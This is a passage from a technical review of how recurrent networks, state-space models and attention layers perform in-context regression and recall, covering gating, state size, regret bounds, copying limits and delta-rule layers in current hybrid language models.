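
ReLU(f − λc) + ReLU(t − λ(1 − c))

where λ is larger than any value that t or f can take. Suppose that λ is 1,000, f is 5, t is 0, and a rounding error makes c equal to 0.01 instead of 0. The first term becomes ReLU(5 − 10), so the output is 0 instead of 5. A gated network can compute ct + (1 − c)f, which gives 4.95.

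With the original ungated conditional, the dictionary program got most tokens wrong even before Petrov and colleagues added random noise to the weights, although it was correct in exact arithmetic. Simplifying the conditional helped. With the noise, the networks with multiplicative gates were the most robust on both programs.

They infer that training is more likely to find the gated solutions. This is plausible, since gradient descent rarely settles on weights that a tiny change would ruin. But the evidence comes from compiled networks with ReLU units, running programs that look up answers without fitting a rule. Sensitivity to noise in one hand-written program doesn't show that every ungated solution is fragile.

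Ordinary units can also learn products well enough for small problems, as the results from Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs and Lee and colleagues' vanilla RNNs suggest. Having to approximate products therefore handicaps the vanilla RNN, probably more as the dimension rises, but it can't be the main problem for the LSTM.

### The narrow range in which LSTM gates work like attention

The known way to make an LSTM implement linear attention is to keep the squashing functions nearly linear, set the recurrent weights (those on the previous output) to zero, and hold the forget gate very close to 1.

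The forget gate shows how narrow this target is. The detailed experiment on Zucchet and colleagues' imitation task used 32-token sequences, so the first token's contribution would pass through 31 later forget gates. If each gate is ½, its value at zero bias, less than a billionth of the contribution remains. To keep 90%, each gate must be about 0.9966, which takes a bias of about 5.7. The sigmoid's slope is about 70 times smaller there than at ½, so learning slows as the gate approaches its target.

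An LSTM that forgets moderately can be good at regression but bad at imitating attention. With a forget gate of 0.9 and 12 examples, the best gradient step that gives older examples less weight leaves 21% of the error, compared with 19% when all examples are weighted equally. In a 32-token imitation task, the same gate would keep less than 4% of the first token's contribution.

Adding a sigmoid gate at the input made the linear recurrent unit much better at imitating the gradient step, so a sigmoid gate doesn't by itself prevent imitation. Unlike an LSTM, though, that unit squashes only one of the two factors in each gate, and its recurrence is linear. The experiments don't vary the LSTM's squashing functions, recurrent weights and forget gate one at a time, so they can't show which matters most.

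The narrow range is still the best-supported explanation for the LSTM's poor imitation of the gradient step, because it applies directly to that experiment. It is no reason to expect the LSTM to do poorly at regression, because a nonlinear network can use its recurrent weights to solve regression by another method.

### The size of the state

To imitate general linear attention with d-dimensional tokens, an LSTM needs about 4d² cells, four for each sum of products. For the six-dimensional teacher, this comes to 144 cells. An LSTM has four matrices that connect its cells to one another, so it would have 82,944 recurrent weights, all of which are zero in the known solution. The attention layer has 108 weights. With 64-dimensional tokens, the LSTM would have over a billion recurrent weights.

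The number of recurrent weights may matter less than this suggests, since fully connecting the units hardly hurt imitation in Zucchet and colleagues' simplified network. But that network's recurrence was linear, while an LSTM's recurrent weights also change its gates.

State size can't explain every failure either. With 20 inputs and a single label, one gradient step needs only 20 sums, which take about 80 LSTM cells. Lee and colleagues' larger GRUs had 128 units in each layer. State size matters more for tasks with many labels, and for least squares, which also needs the products of the inputs with each other.

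Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found that, for image classification from labelled examples, state size predicted in-context learning much better than parameter count did. But architectures with larger states tend to differ in other ways too, because attention and outer products are the usual ways to enlarge the state efficiently.

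Testing with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, has the same problem. One of its two cell types has a matrix state but a linear recurrence, while the other keeps the nonlinear recurrence but has only a vector state, so comparing them changes both the state size and the nonlinearity.

Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, fill this gap with a nonlinear recurrent network that has a matrix state. Its write has two parts:

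Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)

Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

Here H is the state, W is a fixed matrix, and k, v and the forget gate f depend on the input. The model reads the state by multiplying it by a query, as in linear attention.

They trained versions with about 410 million parameters on text and removed the matrix state, the forget gate or both. The table gives the perplexity on two text benchmarks. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

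| Forget gate | State | Numbers in the state | WikiText | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Vector | 1,360 | 33.45 | 302.34 |
| Yes | Vector | 1,360 | 26.95 | 89.44 |
| No | Matrix | 86,016 | 26.41 | 48.03 |
| Yes | Matrix | 86,016 | 22.97 | 33.79 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that state size is the main cause of the improvement. On WikiText, though, the gate alone helps almost as much as the matrix alone. The matrix also adds a product write and a product read, so the table can't separate the effect of a larger state from that of more useful multiplication.

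A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of state size. They varied the key and value dimensions while keeping the number of parameters about the same. By their formula, the state grows in proportion to the key dimension. When that dimension rose from 16 to 64, with the value dimension fixed at 16, perplexity on WikiText fell from 24.24 to 22.97. All versions use the same multiplications, so a larger state does help.

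Each doubling of the state lowered perplexity by 0.6 to 0.7. The smallest matrix state is about 16 times the size of the vector state, or four doublings. If the trend held over those doublings, a vector-sized state would give a perplexity of about 26.8, close to the gated vector network's 26.95. This suggests that state size could account for most of the difference between the matrix and vector networks in language modelling. But this extrapolates well beyond the tested range, and predicting text is a different task from fitting a regression rule.

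The results also suggest that a nonlinear recurrence is not bad in itself. With its matrix state, this network roughly matched Mamba-2, a linear recurrent model, on WikiText and in average accuracy on a set of language tasks.

Its starting point may help. Mishra and colleagues initialize W as the identity matrix. While the values in the state are small, tanh is nearly linear, and the update becomes

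Hₜ ≈ Hₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)kₜvₜᵀ

This is linear attention with a weight on each token and little forgetting. The network therefore starts training close to a form that can compute the gradient step, while an LSTM has to learn such a form by adjusting thousands of recurrent weights. Mishra and colleagues do not test in-context regression, so their results don't show whether their network learns the step.

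### Holding an input until its label arrives

When inputs and labels come as separate tokens, an LSTM can use its previous output to retain x until y arrives, because that output feeds into the gates and the new content. This requires nonzero recurrent weights, whereas the known setting for tokens that combine x and y makes those weights zero. A lower layer could also pass a delayed copy of each token upwards.

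This can't explain the imitation result or the regression result of Zucchet and colleagues, because neither task put the factors in separate tokens. Lee and colleagues did, and with five-dimensional inputs their best LSTM, GRU and vanilla RNN runs all learned the task, so these networks can learn to pair neighbouring tokens.

Separate tokens might still make training slower or less reliable, and they might matter more when the network has to remember many input dimensions. Modern recurrent layers often avoid this problem with a short convolution. For example, Mishra and colleagues' network mixes four neighbouring tokens before it forms keys and values. None of these experiments trains the same LSTM on both joined and separate tokens, so the effect of separating them is unknown.

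### Training signals that fade

The usual explanation for why LSTMs and GRUs learn better than vanilla RNNs is that their gates can carry information across many steps almost unchanged, so the training signal also survives as it passes backwards through those steps. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, point out that this assumes the gates already have useful values. The network has to learn those values, and the training signal for them can also fade.

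In a simple gated network, the new state is zₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)h̃ₜ, where zₜ is the gate and h̃ₜ is the candidate. The training gradient for the gate is the gradient at the new state multiplied by hₜ₋₁ − h̃ₜ. If the gates depend only on the current input, each later step multiplies the gradient at the new state by that step's gate. With gates at ½, about a millionth of it remains after 20 steps, so the gates receive little of the gradient that would move them towards 1 unless they are already near 1.

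Fan and colleagues tested this with sequences that contain two informative tokens among irrelevant ones. The network had to identify which of two groups the informative tokens came from and whether they were equal. If +1 and −1 stand for the two tokens in each group, the product of the informative tokens is +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ. The task therefore requires multiplying distant inputs, although this is much easier than multiplying arbitrary numbers.

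When the informative tokens were at opposite ends of the sequence, the vanilla RNN, LSTM and GRU all learned the task on short sequences. As the sequences grew, the vanilla RNN failed first, and the LSTM and GRU later fell to about 50% accuracy, which is what a network gets by recognizing the group from one token and guessing whether the two are equal.

In a second version, 20% of the training sequences had both informative tokens within the last ten positions. The LSTM and GRU then reached about 90% or more on the long-range test. The vanilla RNN stayed near 50% on long sequences, even with a larger state. When only one group of tokens had short-range examples, the gated networks also improved on the other group, but by less. The gates had evidently learned something about when to store information that did not depend on the particular tokens.

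In-context regression already contains such short-range examples. The last example comes right before the query and contributes as much to the gradient step, on average, as any other. A network that learns to use this example can write earlier ones to its state in the same way. The problem Fan and colleagues identify should therefore be milder in regression than in their hardest task.

The errors of Lee and colleagues' networks support this. With 20-dimensional inputs and no noise, no method can remove more than n/20 of the error using n examples. Their best LSTM had an error of 2.25 after 127 examples, compared with about 20 for always predicting zero, so it must have used at least 18 examples. Since each example takes two tokens, its memory reached back at least 35 tokens. By the same calculation, the best vanilla RNN used at least 12 of the 31 examples it had seen.

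So the best runs had learned to keep information over a fair distance. The average runs did far worse, and fading signals might be one reason.

A theoretical paper suggests when the problem would become serious. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, asks how far back a network can learn a dependency from a limited number of training sequences. If f(ℓ) is the strength of the training signal at a distance of ℓ steps, the required number of sequences grows roughly as

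N(ℓ) ∝ f(ℓ)^(−κ)

The exponent κ is 2 for ordinary noise and larger if the noise has frequent extreme values. If the signal halves every five steps, reaching five steps further takes four times as much data when κ = 2 and eight times as much when κ = 3. If the signal fades more slowly, as a power of the distance, the amount of data needed also grows only as a power of the distance. Livi concludes that slower fading can help a network more than extra data.

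Zucchet and colleagues trained on roughly 19 million regression prompts of only 13 tokens each, so fading signals seem unlikely to have been the main obstacle. They could be on long prompts, and the theory covers LSTMs and GRUs, but neither Livi's main argument nor Fan and colleagues' task concerns in-context gradient steps.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Putting the query first would test how much state size matters. The network could then store q and add yᵢ(xᵢ · q) to a running total after each example. With 20-dimensional inputs and labels, it would store 40 numbers instead of 400. Petrov and colleagues also put the query first, because a state of fixed size can hold a short query more accurately than a long prompt.

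The multiplications would remain, and each write would now have to multiply three quantities, which takes two LSTM layers if the gates act almost linearly. If LSTMs became much better at imitating the gradient step, state size would be a likely cause of their trouble. Otherwise, the squashing functions and the layout of the gates would look more important.

One could test the effect of the recurrent weights with the minLSTM, a simplified LSTM whose gates and new content depend only on the current input. Fan and colleagues include such networks in their study of long-range memory. Training the minLSTM on regression with joined tokens would test whether an LSTM learns the gradient step more easily when its previous output can't affect the gates. The minLSTM would need an extra multiplication at the read because it lacks the LSTM's output gate.

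The most direct experiment would be to initialize an ordinary LSTM with weights that approximate the gradient step, then continue training it on regression. If the weights stayed nearby, the main difficulty would be finding that solution from a random start. If the error fell as the weights moved away, training would be replacing the gradient step with a better algorithm. Repeating the experiment with the LSTM trained only to imitate a fixed attention model would show whether the solution is stable under that objective.

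## What attention can do that multiplicative recurrence cannot do cheaply

Networks such as Mamba multiply input-dependent quantities both when writing to their state and when reading from it, as the gradient step requires, and they are easier to train than an LSTM. Any advantage attention still has over them must come from something other than multiplication.

Arda and colleagues compare attention models with SSMs, both of which have product writes and product reads. The attention layers keep a window of past tokens, and some versions apply a softmax. The SSM layers keep a fixed-size state after a short convolution, and some versions have gates that control how fast the state fades. The division between the two families is partly conventional. RetNet counts as an SSM even though it is linear attention with a fading sum, while the linear attention in this comparison can discard old information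 only by dropping tokens from its window.

### Scoring every prediction

On noisy linear regression, Arda and colleagues measure how much the network's expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor at each step. The sum of these excesses over T steps is the cumulative Bayes regret. It grows in proportion to T if the network never learns, and more slowly, for example as √T or log T, if the excess error shrinks as examples arrive.

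The best possible predictor performs three operations:

- It assembles evidence by multiplying each label by the input that produced it.
- It maintains a belief, which is an estimate of the rule w, by weighting these products and adding them up.
- It addresses the relevant past input, meaning that it finds the input to which the estimate should now apply.

In the standard task, each token already contains an input, its label and the next input, so only computing the belief is difficult. Arda and colleagues make the other operations difficult too by moving the relevant input elsewhere in the sequence. Their theorems cover only what a model can compute with suitable weights.

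### Plain regression

One layer of linear attention, or of an SSM with fixed decay rates, can weight an example only by the number of steps since it arrived, not by how many examples the network has seen so far. This is a handicap when every prediction is scored, because the best learning rate for one gradient step depends on the number of examples N. Without noise, it is 1/(N + D + 1). Small weights suit the end of a long sequence but make the early predictions much too small.

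Arda and colleagues prove that weights of this kind leave a regret of at least about

√T · Σᵢ √(λᵢvᵢ), where vᵢ = λᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼ + σ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the rule along direction i, for inputs scaled to unit variance, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The SSM reaches this bound with weights that fall off exponentially, at a separate rate for each direction. Linear attention gives equal weight to everything in its window. Even with the best window length, its regret is at least 2/√3 times the SSM's, or about 15% larger. The factor grows if the rule varies more in some directions than in others.

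Both results hold only if the total width across all heads is at least the input dimension. A narrower layer cannot keep a separate sum for each coordinate of the input, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

With one input dimension, unit variances and 4,096 steps, for example, the formulas give a regret of 111 for the SSM and 128 for linear attention with its best window, 192 tokens. Lower-order terms reduce each figure by about ten. Always predicting zero gives a regret of about 4,090. Linear attention over the whole sequence gives about 1,020, so a longer memory makes the predictions worse here.

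Neither layer can divide its sum by the number of examples so far, and this shared restriction increases regret far more than the 15% difference between the layers. With that division, the regret in this example falls to about 18 and grows only with log T. Arda and colleagues add the division to both families as a simplified version of the normalization in softmax attention and in some recurrent layers. Plain regression therefore gives little reason to prefer either family.

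Trained models show a similar difference in how they weight their inputs. Arda and colleagues trained a one-layer LLaMA-type transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 on the simpler task of estimating a number from up to 128 noisy observations. When the number stayed fixed, so that all observations should count equally, Mamba-2's error was 1.9 times the transformer's. When the number drifted, so that recent observations should count for more, the transformer's error was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Starting each model from weights that leaned towards the weighting pattern it handled worse cut these larger errors by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The difference is mostly inductive bias, since either model can closely represent both patterns.

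### Labels that arrive late

Suppose that each label belongs to the input from K steps earlier. A linear attention layer takes its key and value from the same token, so it multiplies the label by the wrong input. Making the layer wider or its window longer doesn't fix this, so an earlier layer has to pair each label with the right input. The same problem arises when inputs and labels alternate, but here the gap is longer. One SSM layer can solve it with a convolution that spans K + 1 tokens.

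The SSM then needs to store only its running sums and the last K tokens. Arda and colleagues prove that attention with any fixed number of layers, with or without softmax, needs a window that grows at least as fast as √T to match the SSM's rate of regret. The SSM therefore needs less memory than attention when delays are short and sequences are long.

The test was a prediction task with 30 options and 600 steps. At each step, the network received one option and a number describing the context, and predicted whether a reward would follow. Any reward arrived 16 steps later, with nothing to indicate which option had earned it. A score of 0 means the network did no better than if it had ignored the history, and 1 means it matched the best possible predictor.

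One-layer transformers scored below 0.01. A two-layer transformer of width 16 scored near 0 with a window of 16 tokens, 0.20 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Mamba-2 stayed near 0 until its convolution covered 17 tokens, after which a larger state mattered most. Among models scoring above 0.8, the smallest transformer held 25,697 numbers, including its weights, and the smallest Mamba-2 held 4,909. Excluding weights, they held 16,384 and 1,072.

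These results are the best of several runs, and both models started from weights that favoured a lag of 16. The SSM's advantage also depends on a convolution long enough to cover the delay, and in this experiment a second layer did not make up for one that was too short. The Mamba-2 in the estimation experiment had a convolution of only four tokens.

### Inputs found by content

In the hardest version, each input comes with a key, and each label belongs to the input that last appeared with the same key. The R keys arrive in a new random order in each cycle of R steps, so the right input is not at a fixed offset. The keys are vectors with only about log R dimensions, so they can't all be orthogonal.

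Overlap adds little error to the running estimate of the rule. If the network multiplies a label by the wrong input, the product is as likely to be positive as negative, so these errors average out over many examples. At prediction time, however, the network has to find one particular input, and averaging doesn't help with that.

Suppose there are 32 unit-vector keys in 11 dimensions, and the dot product of any two different keys is less than 1/3 in size. A plain sum of key-value products returns the wanted input plus interference from the other 31. However the keys are chosen, the squared size of that interference is on average at least 1.9 times that of the wanted input. Attention can instead multiply the dot products by 12 and apply a softmax. The right key then scores 12 and every other key less than 4, so the other 31 together get at most about 1% of the weight. Keeping this accuracy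 with twice as many keys only requires raising the multiplier from 12 to about 13.

Arda and colleagues prove that linear attention with any fixed number of layers has regret proportional to T on this task as R grows, regardless of its width or window. The same holds for SSMs whose gates are linear functions of the input. Stacking linear layers can sharpen a match somewhat, because the polynomial degree rises with depth, but a fixed depth limits the degree while the number of competing keys grows.

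Two layers of softmax attention can solve the task with a width of about log R. An SSM can solve it by keeping a separate part of its state for each key and using sigmoid gates to protect that part while other keys arrive, which takes a width proportional to R. Arda and colleagues prove that SSMs with such gates in their first layer and fixed fading rates after it need a width at least on the order of R/log R, which is exponentially larger than the width that suffices for attention.

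A comparison of memory must also count the window of past tokens that the attention layer keeps. The theorem assumes that this window is much longer than R, and in that setting the constructed SSM stores fewer numbers in total than the attention layer.

The same holds in most of the experiments. Arda and colleagues changed the reward task to one with ten options and 256 steps, where the network had to find the option behind each reward by its key. The table gives the smallest tested width that reached a score of 0.8, and the numbers that a network of that width carries in its stored tokens or state. (The transformer had two layers and a 256-token window, and Mamba-2 had two layers.)

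| Keys | Transformer width | Numbers stored | Mamba-2 width | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 16,384 | 64 | 128 |
| 16 | 10 | 10,240 | 256 | 512 |
| 32 | 12 | 12,288 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 64 | 12 | 12,288 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| 128 | 24 | 24,576 | None up to 16,384 | More than 32,768, if any |

The transformer's width hardly changes, while Mamba-2's quadruples each time the number of keys doubles. This is faster than the theorem requires, and some of the growth may come from training. With 128 keys, Mamba-2's score fell from 0.283 to 0.186 when its width doubled from 8,192 to 16,384, although the wider network could have ignored the extra state. On an easier version of the task, Mamba-2 reached 0.8 with 128 keys. All these scores come from the best runs, after extra training on matching rewards to their sources.

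Removing parts of the models shows that the network needs some sharp nonlinear selection, such as softmax, in addition to the multiplications of the gradient step. With 32 keys, the transformer with softmax reached 0.8 in 9 of 35 combinations of width and window. Without softmax it reached 0.8 in none, even though it kept its nonlinear hidden layers. Mamba-2 reached 0.8 in 8 of 24 settings, and in the same 8 when its fading rates no longer depended on the input. It failed in all 24 only when Arda and colleagues also removed the nonlinear functions from its writes.

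### Copying and recall

A network that must repeat its whole input has to store all of it, not just a summary. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove a limit for every model with a fixed-size state. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵇ strings. If a random string contains more than b + 1 bits of information, the model will copy it wrongly more than half the time.

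A two-layer transformer avoids this limit by looking up each token in the input. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same run in the input, and outputs the token that follows it. The width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, although the number of tokens it stores still grows in proportion to that length. The lookup fails if the same run occurs twice with different continuations. In a trained transformer, accuracy began to drop when the repeated runs were five tokens or longer, so it had apparently learned this method.

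The measured gaps between transformers and recurrent models appear well before the recurrent state is full. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. An LSTM with 40 million parameters did not learn to copy 300-letter strings. These strings contain only about 1,410 bits, which fit into forty-five 32-bit numbers. That is far below the counting limit, so the difficulty at this length must be in learning to store and retrieve the letters.

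Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap between language models when they compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes trained on the same text. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, was better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at looking up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, though.

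The order of the prompt matters a great deal. When a short sequence to look up came after the text, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on texts longer than those in training. When it came first, they kept perfect accuracy on longer texts, because they could hold the sequence in their state until the match appeared. With the sequence first, they also did better than two of the three kinds of transformer.

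*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) extends the memory limit to tasks with a one-token answer, such as associative recall, which here means naming the token that followed a given one. If one person runs the network on the sequence and passes only the final state to a second person, who chooses the question, the state must contain the answer to every question the second person could ask. If it has fewer bits than those answers require, some answers will be wrong. The longest sequence a recurrent network can handle is therefore proportional to the size of its state. The limit also applies to linear attention.

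Writing out intermediate steps doesn't let a recurrent network recover information its state has lost, because everything it writes after reading the sequence depends only on that state. A transformer can look back at the original tokens at each step.

### Newer recurrent layers and hybrids

The delta rule reduces interference between keys by subtracting what the state already returns for a key before writing a new value. But a matrix with d-dimensional keys can hold arbitrary values for at most d linearly independent keys, so the subtraction can't help much when many keys share few dimensions. Arda and colleagues' lower bound on width also covers delta-rule updates in the first layer.

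In practice, newer layers have narrowed the gap in recall, but Mishra and colleagues report that transformers still do significantly better than DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting gate. Nonlinear networks with a vector state, both gated and ungated, scored about 20 points lower than the two DeltaNets on retrieval from real text. As with the language-modelling results, the cause could be either their smaller state or their lack of product writes.

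The common remedy is a hybrid that alternates recurrent layers with some attention layers. Wen and colleagues prove that adding one transformer layer at the end of a recurrent network lets it compute, in principle, whatever a transformer can when both write out their steps. Only the added layer has to store the past tokens.

Hybrids can also gain from better recurrence. When Mishra and colleagues replaced a single recurrent layer in existing hybrids with their nonlinear matrix-state layer, scores on LongBench, a benchmark of long texts, rose by up to 8 points. This suggests that recurrent layers still handle some long-context work in models with a few attention layers. The gain doesn't measure how much of the recall gap attention closes, because those models already contained attention.

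### What the network must keep

Whether in-context learning needs stored tokens depends mainly on whether the network can summarize the examples before the question arrives. In regression it can, because the sums needed for least squares or a gradient step take up the same space however many examples there are. Neither method needs softmax or stored tokens, and if each label arrives a fixed delay after its input, the network only needs a short buffer to match them.

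In copying and open-ended recall, any detail might matter later, so the memory has to grow with the amount of information the network may have to return. Attention's memory grows automatically because it stores each token, whereas a recurrent network needs a large enough state from the start.

Softmax solves the separate problem of picking one item out of many similar ones. Linear attention can fail at this even when it keeps every token in its window. Mamba-2, which keeps no past tokens, succeeds when there are few enough keys, but it needs more width for each additional key.

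Real prompts can require both kinds of learning. Given a list of French words with their English translations, a model can look up a query that already appears in the list, but it needs a general rule to translate a new word. Miller and colleagues' counterfactual regression task also combined the two. With enough examples, the LSTM and GRU did about as well as the transformer on that task, so a fixed-size state can be large enough for recall when the prompt is short.

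## Gradient steps in the recurrent layers of language models

Some current language models contain recurrent layers that take a gradient step for every token. The step is built into the formula for updating the state, so it happens whatever the network's weights, trained or untrained. By contrast, the linear attention layers and gated networks in the earlier regression experiments could have computed many other functions, and learned to compute a gradient step during training.

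von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, reserve the word "mesa-optimizer" for an optimization process that a model acquires through training. They describe DeltaNet as "hardwired" to take one gradient step at each point in the sequence. Tian and colleagues use the word more broadly and apply it to GRIL, although they built the step into its design. The narrower use is more helpful for language models, since a gradient step in DeltaNet is no evidence about what training tends to find.

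### The delta rule as a gradient step

In a delta-rule layer, the state is a matrix M, and multiplying it by a key k gives the value that the layer currently returns for that key. When a token brings a new pair of key k and value v, the squared error on that pair is

ℓ(M) = ½‖v − Mk‖²

Its gradient with respect to M is −(v − Mk)kᵀ, so one gradient step with learning rate β gives

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

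This is the delta rule.

Multiplying the new state by the same key shows how much of the error is left:

(1 − β‖k‖²)(v − Mk)

For a key of length 1, β = 1 removes the error and β = ½ halves it. If the key is long enough that β‖k‖² exceeds 2, the step increases the error. Gated DeltaNet, the version with a forgetting gate, therefore scales its keys to length 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this scaling as necessary for stability.

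Suppose the key (1, 0) first comes with the value 2 and later with the value 5. Linear attention adds the two products and returns 7 for this key. The delta rule with β = 1 replaces the old value and returns 5, which is right for a memory if the text has updated a fact. But in a regression problem where 2 and 5 are noisy measurements of the same quantity, the best answer would be closer to their average, 3.5.

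### Memory as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, place these layers in a common framework. They treat a layer as a memory function m that should return the value vᵢ for each key kᵢ, and measure its failure by

½ Σᵢ γᵢ ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

The designer of a layer then chooses the weight γᵢ for each pair, the kind of function m can be, and how the layer minimizes the loss.

If m is a matrix and all pairs count equally, exact minimization is least squares. Linear attention instead takes a single batch gradient step, which is exact only if the keys are orthogonal and have length 1. In that case DeltaNet with β = 1 gives the same result, because writing to one key doesn't change what the state returns for another, but the two layers differ when keys overlap.

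Gated DeltaNet multiplies the state by a number α between 0 and 1, then takes a delta-rule step from the scaled-down state. Wang and colleagues show that, apart from a rescaling of the values, this is a gradient step on the squared error plus a penalty on large states, so multiplying by α acts like weight decay in ordinary training.

Longhorn, another recurrent layer, chooses the new state by weighing the error on the current pair against the size of the change. It minimizes

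½‖M − Mₜ₋₁‖² + (δ/2)‖v − Mk‖²

The exact solution is again the delta rule, now with β = δ/(1 + δ‖k‖²). Since β‖k‖² stays below 1, the step can't overshoot. (Wang and colleagues print the numerator as 1 instead of δ. That must be a slip, since the step would then vanish for large δ, while they correctly give its limit as 1/‖k‖².)

The table also includes three other designs, as described by Tian and colleagues. Test-Time Training (TTT) makes the state a small model that learns during the forward pass. Titans uses a deep network as its memory. MesaNet builds on the mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues designed to solve the least-squares problem at every token.

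| Layer | What it tries to reduce | Weight of past pairs | How it does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Squared recall error | Equal | One batch gradient step from zero |
| Mamba-2 and other gated linear attention | Squared recall error | Less for older pairs | One batch step on the weighted loss |
| DeltaNet | Squared recall error | Equal in the loss, but later steps can overwrite earlier ones | One gradient step per token |
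| Gated DeltaNet | Recall error plus a penalty on large states | Older pairs fade | One gradient step per token |
| Longhorn | Recall error on the current pair plus the change in the state | Past pairs count only through the old state | Exact solution for each token |
| TTT | Error in reconstructing the current token | Past tokens count only through the old state | Gradient steps on the state |
| Titans | Recall error of a deep network | Weight decay makes older content fade | Gradient steps on chunks of tokens, with momentum |
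| Mesa-layer and MesaNet | Recall error, plus a penalty on large states in the mesa-layer | Equal in the mesa-layer | Solution of the whole problem at each token |

Softmax attention also fits the framework, at least when keys and queries have length 1. It weights each key-value pair by the similarity of its key to the query, then finds the constant that best fits the values under those weights, which is their weighted average. This involves no gradient step, so a layer can fit the framework without performing gradient descent.

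A more exact method does not always give a better memory. Wang and colleagues ran several layers with no trained parameters on a sequence whose behaviour changed a quarter of the way through. Least squares with equal weights still had a high error long after the change because it could not discount the earlier data. Softmax attention adapted quickly, since the old keys were unlike the new ones, while linear attention did worst.

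### What the inner loss measures

All of these layers reduce a recall error. Their keys and values are learned functions of the tokens and need not match the inputs and labels of the user's task. In the regression experiments they do match, because the best key is the input x and the best value is its label y.

The French prompt from the beginning shows how they can differ. A delta-rule layer might store each English word under its French counterpart. Its inner loss would then be zero if it returned "house" for "maison" and "cat" for "chat". But optimizing on these two pairs could not teach the layer that "chien" means "dog", which has to come from the model's trained weights.

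The inner loss is still related to prediction, because ordinary training adjusts the keys and values so that the inner steps help the model predict the next token. A short convolution can make each key represent the previous token and each value the current one, so that the state learns which token followed which. Wang and colleagues show that even plain linear attention with such a convolution can solve a recall task with many pairs if the token embeddings are orthogonal, with no other trained parameters. Such a layer learns to predict the next token, but only from pairs that have already occurred in the text.

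### Delta-rule layers in current models

Recent models in Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, use Gated DeltaNet in most of their layers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* describes a hybrid design with linear attention from "Gated Delta Networks". According to Qwen's model cards, the versions with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters both repeat a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so 24 of 32 layers are recurrent in the smaller model and 45 of 60 in the larger.

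Each recurrent layer of the smaller model has 32 value heads with 128-dimensional keys and values. If each head keeps its own state matrix, the model takes 768 gradient steps for every token, each on a different matrix. So, in a trivial sense, a widely available language model performs gradient descent in its forward pass. These steps minimize the recall error, and each matrix can store arbitrary values for at most 128 independent keys.

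*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) keeps the ratio of three to one. Its Gated DeltaNet hybrid did better than a model with only full attention on eight of nine selected benchmarks, and better than a hybrid whose other layers used short-window attention on seven of the nine. According to the report, these results do not isolate which component causes each improvement.

Other designs modify the step. Kimi Delta Attention lets each dimension of the key fade at its own rate (equations in *Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). After the fading, it writes with the same gradient step as before, using a single learning rate.

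*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates the strength with which the layer erases an old value from the strength with which it writes the new one. If these strengths are single numbers e and w, the write becomes

e((w/e)v − Mk)kᵀ

This is still a gradient step, but towards a rescaled value.

The same paper compares this layer with Mamba-2 and Kimi Delta Attention inside a hybrid model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active for each token. The versions differ only in the recurrent layer and in small adjustments that keep the parameter counts equal. The tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense can show which layer makes a better language model, but not whether the model learns from the examples in a prompt by taking gradient steps.

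Developers also choose these layers because a fixed-size state reduces the computation needed to process long texts, a reason that has little to do with in-context gradient descent. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Qwen-style hybrids for a model that works inside code editors, where inputs are short and arrive one at a time. Every hybrid was slower in that setting than a comparable model with only attention, so the developers did not adopt the design. They attributed the slower speed to immature software and expected the gap to shrink.

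### Optimizers that transformers acquired in training

A transformer has no delta rule built in, so von Oswald and colleagues could test whether training produces an optimizer. They trained transformers to predict the next observation in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus some noise, and each sequence has a new random W. To predict well, the network has to estimate W from the observations so far, for example by reducing

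L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where sᵢ is an observation and Φ is the estimate of W. This is in-context regression in which each observation is first a label and then an input. The difference from the earlier experiments is that the network trained only on predicting what comes next, as language models do.

A network has to pair neighbouring observations before it can reduce this loss. After training, a linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, so the transformers had learned the pairing themselves.

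When von Oswald and colleagues supplied the pairs directly, a single layer of linear attention learned to take one gradient step and learned a starting value for Φ. Networks with six linear layers were harder to interpret, but their weights were simple enough that 16 numbers could describe each attention head instead of 3,200. Networks with weights between the original and simplified ones performed almost as well. The layers behaved like a method that gradually corrects the inputs for uneven spread before taking a gradient step.

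The evidence for standard softmax transformers is less direct and does not identify their algorithm with certainty. The errors of models with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as those of three and seven steps of this method did. The researchers had tuned the method for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers. When the observations had enough dimensions, linear attention could also replace softmax attention in any one layer after the first with little loss. The first layer needed the softmax to copy neighbouring observations accurately.

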